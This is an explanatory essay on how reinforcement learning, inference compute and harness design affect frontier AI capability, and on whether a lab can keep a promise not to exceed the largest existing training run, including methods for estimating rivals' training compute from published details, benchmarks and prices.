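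### How a model learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions and coding tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure, which repeats four steps thousands of times.

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch. In most of their experiments, a batch had 48 problems with 16 attempts each. An attempt could have up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and a solution of up to 2,048 tokens.

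2. A checking program scores each attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

3. The training program subtracts the average score for the problem from each attempt's score. The difference is the attempt's advantage.

4. The training program adjusts the parameters so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in the other attempts less likely. It limits how much any one token can count, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much.

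Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes every step in a correct attempt more likely, including steps that didn't help. But over many problems, useful habits such as checking a result appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, so the model acquires them. It can also find methods that nobody showed it, because the program checks only the answer.

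If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A lab therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped a problem once the model solved it in at least 90 percent of attempts.

Reinforcement learning uses compute both to write attempts and to learn from them. Khatri and colleagues used some of their chips to write attempts and the rest to update the parameters. A batch of 768 attempts has up to 11 million tokens. Writing takes two operations per parameter per token and learning takes six, so a batch takes up to 7×10^17 FLOP with their model of 8 billion parameters. The model gets 768 scores from that compute, one for each attempt. Pretraining on 11 million tokens would take three quarters as much compute and give the model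 feedback on every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each FLOP as pretraining does.

### Equal loss and unequal capability

Despite this inefficiency, reinforcement learning has improved models a great deal. The cleanest evidence comes from models with nearly the same pretraining loss. Faisal reports pairs of losses and scores from Kaplan's comparison, which used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column gives scores on the public index, taken from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

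| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

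On Anthropic's index, o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. If cuts in loss had kept adding points at that rate, OpenAI would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3 by pretraining alone. Reaching a loss that low took a long time. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that even GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

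Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss will be at least fairly capable, but that a mediocre loss doesn't limit how capable a lab can make the model afterwards.

The table shows the combined effect of reinforcement learning and of letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Ord attributes most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to longer reasoning, which reinforcement learning had made productive. The Claude scores fit this, since the update to 3.6 added 3 points and 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, added another 7. Labs also use other kinds of fine-tuning after pretraining, which may account for some of the gains. The second premise still fails, because the gains came with almost no improvement in pretraining.

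### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is a better case for comparing training compute, because equal losses don't show how much compute each model took. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less compute, although the exact amounts are uncertain. Each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, continuing that pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining.

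Until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that with the new post-training methods, a lab could reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Spending the $2 million on the new methods would give similar performance with $20 million of pretraining.

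OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 instead. But running a larger model through practice tasks takes more time and compute, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more post-training data. It was also in a hurry. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

The largest-run rule would have given the wrong answer for both models. If GPT-4.5 was the largest run so far, OpenAI broke the rule by training it. Yet GPT-4.5 scored 137.2 on the public index, below both o1's score from two months earlier and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before it. OpenAI followed the rule when it trained GPT-5, because at least one larger run already existed, so it would not have counted as advancing the frontier. But GPT-5 scored 150.0, the highest of any model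 released by then.

GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 is far larger than the uncertainty in the scores. The confidence interval for GPT-4.5 runs from 131 to 139. GPT-5's lead over the previous best model, OpenAI's o3-pro at 148.8, is within the margin of error. GPT-5 was therefore much more capable than GPT-4.5, which came from a larger training run, but it may have moved the frontier only slightly.

More compute did not always mean a higher rank for other models of the time either. xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, which Epoch AI thought was slightly more than GPT-4.5 cost, and it scored 147.4, below GPT-5. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth took more than three times as much compute as GPT-4 but did not clearly outperform the best rival models. Both o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less compute than Behemoth.

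Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the whole effort behind GPT-5 probably took more compute than the effort behind GPT-4.5. This is a good argument for limiting research compute, but not for limiting the compute used in a single training run.

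Epoch AI also expected the exception to be brief. Expanding post-training had added little to total compute because post-training was such a small part of it, but once it was large, better models would again need larger training runs. OpenAI's pretraining loss started to improve again with GPT-5.3, which fits this prediction, although better methods could also have contributed.

### How returns grow with compute

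Khatri and colleagues carried out the first large systematic study of how results improve with more reinforcement learning. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, mostly on mathematics problems. They found that the share of held-out problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the model's pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the best method in the study by Khatri and colleagues, B was about 2.

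| Compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One third of C_mid | 10% |
| C_mid | 50% |
| 3 times C_mid | 90% |
| 10 times C_mid | 99% |

Increasing compute ninefold takes the model from 10% to 90% of the total gain, and further compute adds almost nothing. The scaling law for pretraining does not level off this abruptly.

The curves were also predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the second half. A lab that promised to stop at a certain level could therefore use the early part of a run to forecast when it would reach that level, at least on tasks like those it trained on.

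But the ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of problems, all of which a lab can change. With some older training methods, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer attempts slowed learning at first but led to a higher final score. Starting from a larger pretrained model helped most. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. These models were small by the standards of leading labs, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the results make it likely that better methods raise capability at constant compute in this stage too.

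### Whether the cheap gains are over

Ord argued in October 2025 that the returns to reinforcement learning compute were poor and that labs would soon be unable to afford much more improvement from it. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising by roughly the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to run the model raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o3 is fairly consistent with this estimate: a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from 26 to 88 percent.

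To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord uses outside estimates that increasing training compute 100-fold improves a model about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. Reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute for the same gain, so it would have to grow a millionfold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, the usual step between GPT generations.

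Labs could make the early increases in reinforcement learning compute because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning used 1 percent as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10 percent as much for o3, the tenfold increase raised total training compute by only about 9 percent. Once the two stages use equal amounts of compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

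Ord's slope looks much worse than the one Khatri and colleagues measured, where four times the compute took a model from 20 to 80 percent of the possible gain, but the two slopes measure different things. Khatri and colleagues tested a small model on problems very similar to its training problems and left the earliest part of each run out of the fit. The OpenAI charts Ord used cover a much longer stretch of training and a separate test. Ord's evidence is more relevant for predicting how capable a frontier model will become, but it is limited. It comes mainly from one competition and one company, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts.

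How close labs are to the compute-intensive part of the curve depends on how much reinforcement learning they already do, and few figures have been published. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of pretraining, far less than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a fifth. The lower figure is more plausible because, even at the chips' full BF16 speed, 100,000 hours allow only about 3.6×10^23 FLOP. That is 11 percent of the 3.3×10^24 FLOP that the standard formula gives for pretraining the underlying model.

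Other labs quickly increased the share of training compute they used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning took about as much compute as its pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure combines both stages in a single total, so it shows that reinforcement learning took less than 10^26 FLOP for most of that year's Claude models, but not what share of the total it was.

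Progress did not slow, as it might have if the easy gains had ended in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still active, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's best scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The writer suspects that both companies sped up when they began large-scale reasoning training. Many people credit coding agents with Anthropic's acceleration, but agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's.

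If so, the faster progress lasted well beyond the initial jump, which counts somewhat against Ord. But OpenAI's pretraining was improving again in 2026, so progress that year can't show that reinforcement learning alone was still producing gains.

### Counting reinforcement learning in the total

The obvious fix is to apply the largest-run rule to pretraining and reinforcement learning together, as a cumulative count does. A lab that pretrained a model with 10^26 FLOP and then added 10^27 FLOP of reinforcement learning would report 1.1×10^27 FLOP, rather than the 10^26 it would report if only pretraining counted. A lab already at the limit would have to cut pretraining to do more reinforcement learning.

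Counting pretraining and post-training compute together doesn't change the result for GPT-5, because Epoch AI's comparison already included post-training. The combined count also treats all FLOPs as equal, although an extra FLOP can improve a model far more in one stage than in the other.

Ord's rates can be turned into a rough formula. Suppose a lab changes its pretraining compute from P₁ to P₂ and its reinforcement learning compute from R₁ to R₂. If the two effects simply add up, which is an assumption, the gain in GPT generations is

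gain = ½ log₁₀(P₂ / P₁) + ⅙ log₁₀(R₂ / R₁)

A 1 percent increase in reinforcement learning compute is then worth a third as much as a 1 percent increase in pretraining compute. But when reinforcement learning is a hundredth the size of pretraining, that 1 percent takes a hundredth as many FLOP, so each FLOP is worth about 33 times as much as a FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI was more optimistic and thought that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. The table shows how many FLOP of extra pretraining one extra FLOP of reinforcement learning replaces on each view, assuming that Epoch AI's two triplings are equally useful.

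| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Ord's rates | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 33% | 1 | 3 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 1 |

Suppose the reference run took 10^26 FLOP, with 99 percent for pretraining and 1 percent for reinforcement learning. A second lab uses the same total but gives a quarter of it to reinforcement learning. At Ord's rates, its model is as good as one with the reference run's reinforcement learning and 2.2 times its pretraining. The second lab could match the reference model with 55 percent of that total. Ord's rates are the pessimistic ones, so the real advantage may be larger.

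Giving reinforcement learning a fixed extra weight would not solve this. A weight of 33 would be right for the models of early 2024 but about a hundred times too high for Grok 4. The right weight also depends on the pretrained model, as the mixture-of-experts experiment showed, and on the task. Reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check the answer, while better pretraining helps more evenly across tasks.

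The problem shrinks as labs divide their compute more sensibly. If the reference run splits its compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, as Grok 4's apparently did, a lab that uses the same total but puts a quarter of it into reinforcement learning gains the equivalent of only 19 percent more pretraining at Ord's rates. To do much better without a larger run, the lab would need better training methods or a way to get better results from the finished model.

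## Compute spent when the model is used

A finished model can work on a problem for a second or a week without any change in its training compute, and models now often do much better when they have more time, more attempts or more copies of themselves. The third premise of the argument for the largest-run rule, that training fixes what a model can do, was closer to the truth when chatbots answered immediately.

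### Ways to spend more on one problem

The simplest way to use more compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Reinforcement learning has taught recent models to do this productively, so they can check their steps and abandon an approach that fails. On long tasks, the text eventually exceeds what the model can process at once. The software that runs the model then replaces the older part with a summary, a technique called compaction.

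Longer reasoning helps most when the model can test its own work, for example by running code. It helps little when the model lacks a necessary fact or can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports an example in *More compute, more capability*. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

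A user can also run the model many times on the same problem. If nobody can check the answers, the usual method is to choose the most common one, which removes random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 20 percent of the time. With enough attempts, the right answer almost always wins. But if the model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to win. In both cases, about a hundred attempts nearly settle the result, so more attempts add little.

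An automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, makes repeated attempts much more valuable. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 1 in 10,000, this chance is 1 percent with 100 attempts and 63 percent with 10,000. But the checker has to be very reliable. If it accepts one bad answer in 1,000, it will accept about ten bad answers to this problem for every good one, however many attempts the model makes.

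In search, a program uses compute to extend several promising partial solutions, score them and continue from the best. Search works only as well as the program can judge partial solutions, and in a game it adds little once play is nearly perfect. Villalobos and Atkinson tested search on the board game Hex for Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) and found that playing strength followed an S-shaped curve as the program searched more positions.

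Teams of agents combine these methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles in which independent agents write and test programs in separate workspaces. A later step checks their solutions and revises the answers. Adding agents stops helping when the work can't be divided or when the agents all make the same mistake.

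The best method depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. Splitting the tokens among several shorter attempts worked best on questions that need no tools, and worst on tasks like software engineering, where each action changes the state of the environment. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and resubmitting helped on every benchmark, even when the models weren't told whether their answers were right. On some benchmarks, the models scored highest when they were told, but users often have no equivalent of this feedback.

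Even where using more tokens keeps improving results, each additional token helps less. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems at token budgets from 100,000 to 100 million, using Elo, the rating scale from chess. Making ten times as many independent attempts as an opponent gives ten-to-one odds of having the best attempt, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. The agents kept improving throughout the range, but at the largest budgets they gained less than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that stage, it would have been better to use extra tokens to start again and keep the best result than to continue, provided that someone could recognise the best result.

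### The exchange rate between training and inference

Researchers usually express the trade-off in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much training compute a developer could save by using more compute each time the model runs.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
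| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

These estimates predate reasoning models and rest on Hex and on early systems for writing code and solving mathematics problems. The authors had little confidence in the last row because they extrapolated far beyond their data. They also noted that companies had a reason to sell versions that were cheap to run. More capable versions of the same models could therefore exist for internal use or for a few customers.

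Ord gave a single rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A newer comparison suggests a slightly better rate for one test. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond, while models trained with 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The models with less training compute therefore needed 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude more, which implies a factor of almost 0.9 in Ord's formula. The difference in inference compute may be smaller than the difference in tokens, because models trained with less compute are often smaller and use fewer operations per token.

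Suppose the reference run took 10^26 FLOP and a lab has trained a model with 10^25 FLOP using the same methods, so it is one order of magnitude behind. At Ord's rate, the lab can make this up by using 27 times the usual inference compute, an increase of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude. To match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the reference, it needs about 720 times the usual inference compute, or 2.9 orders of magnitude. If a normal answer takes 10,000 tokens, these amounts are 270,000 and 7.2 million tokens, both within the range that McFadyen and colleagues tested.

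The owner of the reference model can also spend more on inference, and would then be ahead again. The trade between training and inference compute has limits. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* puts its useful range at a few orders of magnitude. Ord similarly noted in 2025 that many techniques then reached a plateau that no amount of extra inference could overcome, although labs were quickly finding ways to raise it.

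Ord's main conclusion was that laws that apply above a threshold of training compute can miss models that use a lot of inference. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference might perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, yet it would stay below every threshold. The largest-run rule could miss such a model too, because it also counts only training compute.

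Adding inference compute to the training total would not close this gap. A model with 450 billion active parameters uses about 9×10^19 FLOP to process 100 million tokens, which is less than a millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run, so one spectacular result would hardly change the total. Counting all customer use would change it a great deal, because commercial models usually take more compute to deploy than to train, but the total would then mostly measure how many customers the lab has. Ord also points out that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone uses the object.

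### o3 and the ARC-AGI test

The best-known early demonstration of inference scaling came in December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples. Larger models had made little progress on it, with scores rising only from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports how a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored on the organisation's own test at two levels of compute. The results below are for 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had not published.

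| | Lower budget | Higher budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The higher budget used about 172 times as much compute and roughly halved the failures. ARC Prize has revised the costs since 2024, and these figures use the later price of o3-pro. People could solve the puzzles for about $5 each.

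OpenAI's earlier o1 models had scored between 25 and 32 percent, so most of the improvement was already there at the lower budget, and some accounts of this result give the extra spending too much credit. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and it later released a different version. The result does show that the same weights could solve many more puzzles with more attempts. It also shows a weakness of general exchange rates between pretraining and inference compute, because more pretraining had barely helped on this test, so no realistic increase in it would have replaced the extra inference.

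By July 2026, the same level of performance cost $0.02 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 89.0 percent at that price, about 228,000 times cheaper than o3's expensive run. Some of this drop in cost may reflect training on similar puzzles, but even a much smaller drop would have made the 2024 result affordable for ordinary users.

Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now all score 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 also scores 95.8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games without instructions.

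### Cyberattacks at a published budget

AISI has run some of the clearest recent tests of how inference compute affects what models can do. One of them, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this attack and another on an industrial control system. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

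AISI reports that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The new checkpoint was also the first model to complete the industrial attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, so this improvement came partly from changed weights. The earlier gain, when the token budget rose from 10 to 100 million, came only from using more tokens.

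The token budget also affects estimates of how capable the best models are. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time, in hours of skilled human work. On shorter cyber tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizon was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. Testing only at the smaller budget would have underestimated both the frontier and how fast it was advancing.

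### Whether an expensive result advances the frontier

Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, the same amount as the reference run. The model has 450 billion active parameters, and using it costs $10 per million tokens. The lab releases it in March with a normal budget of 10,000 tokens per task and does not change the weights afterward. In June, a customer pays for 100 times the normal budget on a hard problem. In September, the lab uses 10,000 times the normal budget and solves a problem that no person or machine had solved before.

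| Budget | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Equivalent training compute at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $0.10 | 10^26 FLOP |
| 100 | 1 million | $10 | 2.5×10^27 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 100 million | $1,000 | 6.3×10^28 FLOP |

The last figure applies Ord's rule at about the limit of its range, and performance on many tasks would plateau before that point. But the September result could easily be beyond anything a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would produce at the normal budget.

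There is a good case that the September result was an advance. Before then, nobody knew that an AI system could solve the problem. Rivals now know it is possible and may try harder to match it. For society, what AI can do matters more than what it costs, and a result that cost $1,000 can do as much harm as a cheaper one.

The lab can also train its next model on the solution, so that the new model needs less compute to do the same thing. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program played against itself, using search to choose better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days, the program with search had an Elo rating of 5,185, far above the best human players. Training had also put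 some of what search found into the network's weights, and without search the network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional. Ord thought the same loop might work for language models but was unsure how much it would improve them.

The case against is that the lab changed nothing in September. The customer from June could have paid $1,000 and solved the problem first, and it would be strange to say that either the customer or the lab had then broken the lab's promise. The model had the capability from the day it was released, and the September run only revealed it. An expensive result also spreads slowly. Ord notes that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

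The claim that anyone could have paid for the extra compute is only sometimes true. It is true of AISI's cyber tests, where using a larger budget required no special skill. It is false for a model that the lab keeps to itself, because outsiders can't pay to use the model at all. It is also false when the result depends on difficult engineering. Frieder scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with an open model running on four modest L4 chips for twelve hours, which is at most about 4×10^19 FLOP at the chips' full FP8 speed. Anyone could have afforded the chips, but the system also required compressing the model, rewriting parts of the software that ran it and training on records of earlier attempts. Frieder concludes that no single component explained the score.

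The stronger view is that using more compute to run a released model does not by itself advance the frontier. If the lab advanced the frontier, it did so by training and releasing a model that could make use of the extra compute. Training another model on the results would be a further step, and a cumulative count of that model's compute would include the compute used to generate them.

### A point or a curve

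This answer makes sense only if the frontier is a curve of capability against spending. For each budget b, let F(b) be the highest score that any existing system reaches by spending b or less per task. A new system advances the frontier if it scores above F(b) at some budget b within an agreed range. In the example, the March, June and September results are three points on one curve, and the later two did not move it.

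Comparing models at a single token budget can hide an advance. Suppose the best existing model scores 60 percent with 10,000 tokens and 70 percent with 100 million, and a lab releases a model that scores 50 and 85 percent at the same budgets. The lab could cite the smaller budget to say it had kept its promise not to advance the frontier, even though its model is well ahead at the larger one. This is a realistic worry because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones did.

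The curve has to describe whole systems, including the harness, which is the software that passes information between the model and its task. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used two harnesses. The standard one carried forward only the notes the model selected. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. The costs are for a whole test run.

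| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapter raised the score and lowered the cost at every setting. It therefore moved the whole curve of score against cost, which a larger budget does not do, and it required no new weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar gain for GPT-5.6. A lab can therefore advance the frontier by building a better harness, without a training run, which contradicts the third premise even when the frontier is a curve.

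The table also shows why F(b) has to use the best result at or below each cost. With the standard harness, maximum effort cost less than medium effort and scored much higher, perhaps because better planning saved later work. Plotting every setting separately would suggest that spending more made the model worse.

The choice of harness can change which lab is ahead. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 percent. With provider adapters, Astra scores 100 percent and Fable 97.7 percent. A promise not to advance the frontier would have to cover each model's performance with its best available harness, since a determined user will choose that harness.

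The main drawback of a curve is the compute needed to measure it. McFadyen and colleagues used data from 71 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, so testing one model could take almost 18 billion tokens. AISI is trying to forecast results at high budgets from runs with smaller ones. Until those forecasts are reliable, the top of the curve will be uncertain, and it will keep becoming more important as large budgets become cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

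A lab that wants to stay behind the frontier therefore has to test a new model before release with far more compute than most customers use today, because after release it can no longer decide how much compute other people use.

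## Estimating and comparing rival labs' compute from outside

To follow the largest-run rule, a lab has to know how large its rivals' training runs were, but developers of the leading closed models rarely publish that. The fourth premise is that outsiders can work it out anyway. They have several methods, all of which depend on assumptions that can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Published details

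Epoch AI prefers to calculate a model's training compute from its size and training data when the developer has published enough detail. Meta published both figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

Some developers report only the hardware they used and how long it ran. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that training iGPT-L, a version of its image-generating model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimated the training compute at 8.1×10^21 FLOP, assuming 30 percent utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak speed is 1.25×10^14 operations per second. Assuming 50 percent utilisation would raise the estimate to 1.35×10^22 FLOP.

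Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three confidence ratings, with these 90 percent confidence intervals:

| Rating | Typical basis | 90% interval | Range for an estimate of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Reported figures, or hardware details with only utilisation assumed | 3 times either way | 3.3×10^25 to 3×10^26 |
| Likely | Further details are ambiguous | 10 times either way | 10^25 to 10^27 |
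| Speculative | Guesses about training time and hardware | 31 times either way | 3.2×10^24 to 3.1×10^27 |

Epoch AI's confidence rating for a model reflects whichever is least certain of its compute, size and training data, so some compute estimates are more reliable than their rating suggests. Epoch AI rates GPT-4 Speculative because it had to rely on secondhand reports about the model's hardware and training time. If two models are both rated Speculative and one compute estimate is twice the other, there is only about a 59 percent chance that the model with the higher estimate took more compute, assuming the errors are independent and as large as the rating allows.

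### Benchmark scores

When a developer has published almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. Combining many benchmarks and fitting the curves only to models with similar algorithmic efficiency both make the estimate more reliable. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

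This method is poorly suited to the largest-run rule because it assumes that a better model must have taken more compute. If a lab's methods were a year ahead of those used for the fitted models, the estimate would be about six times the compute the lab actually used, at the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated. Observers would attribute the lab's success to a huge run when it came from better algorithms. Epoch AI recommends excluding these estimates from any study of how scores depend on compute.

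### Price and speed

Outsiders can also infer the size of a model from what its developer charges. Vladimir Nesov does this in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. He uses the price of input tokens, the text a customer sends to the model, because the cost of processing them depends mainly on the number of active parameters. Each token takes two operations per active parameter, so

N = p × (1 − m) × s × u / (2 × c)

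where N is the number of active parameters, p the price per token and m the gross margin, which is the share of the price left after the cost of serving the model. The chip has a peak speed s and costs c per second, and u is its utilisation.

Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens, and Nesov assumed a gross margin of about 70 percent. The first row of the table shows the result if Anthropic serves the model on H100s that cost $2 an hour and trained it on 60 tokens per active parameter. The other rows change one or two of the assumptions.

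| Gross margin | Utilisation | Tokens per parameter | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 60 | 540 billion | 1.0×10^26 |
| 80% | 40% | 60 | 360 billion | 4.7×10^25 |
| 70% | 65% | 60 | 880 billion | 2.8×10^26 |
| 70% | 65% | 120 | 880 billion | 5.5×10^26 |

The same price is compatible with a twelvefold range of training compute, partly because compute rises with the square of a model's size if the ratio of training text to parameters stays the same. Doubling the estimated size therefore quadruples the estimated compute.

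The margin is often a guess too. Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.6. Nesov thought Mythos 5 had probably taken at most four times the compute of Opus 4, and so had at most twice as many active parameters. From this he concluded that its margin might be above 70 percent. He estimated the margin from an assumption about compute, but someone could just as well estimate compute from an assumption about the margin.

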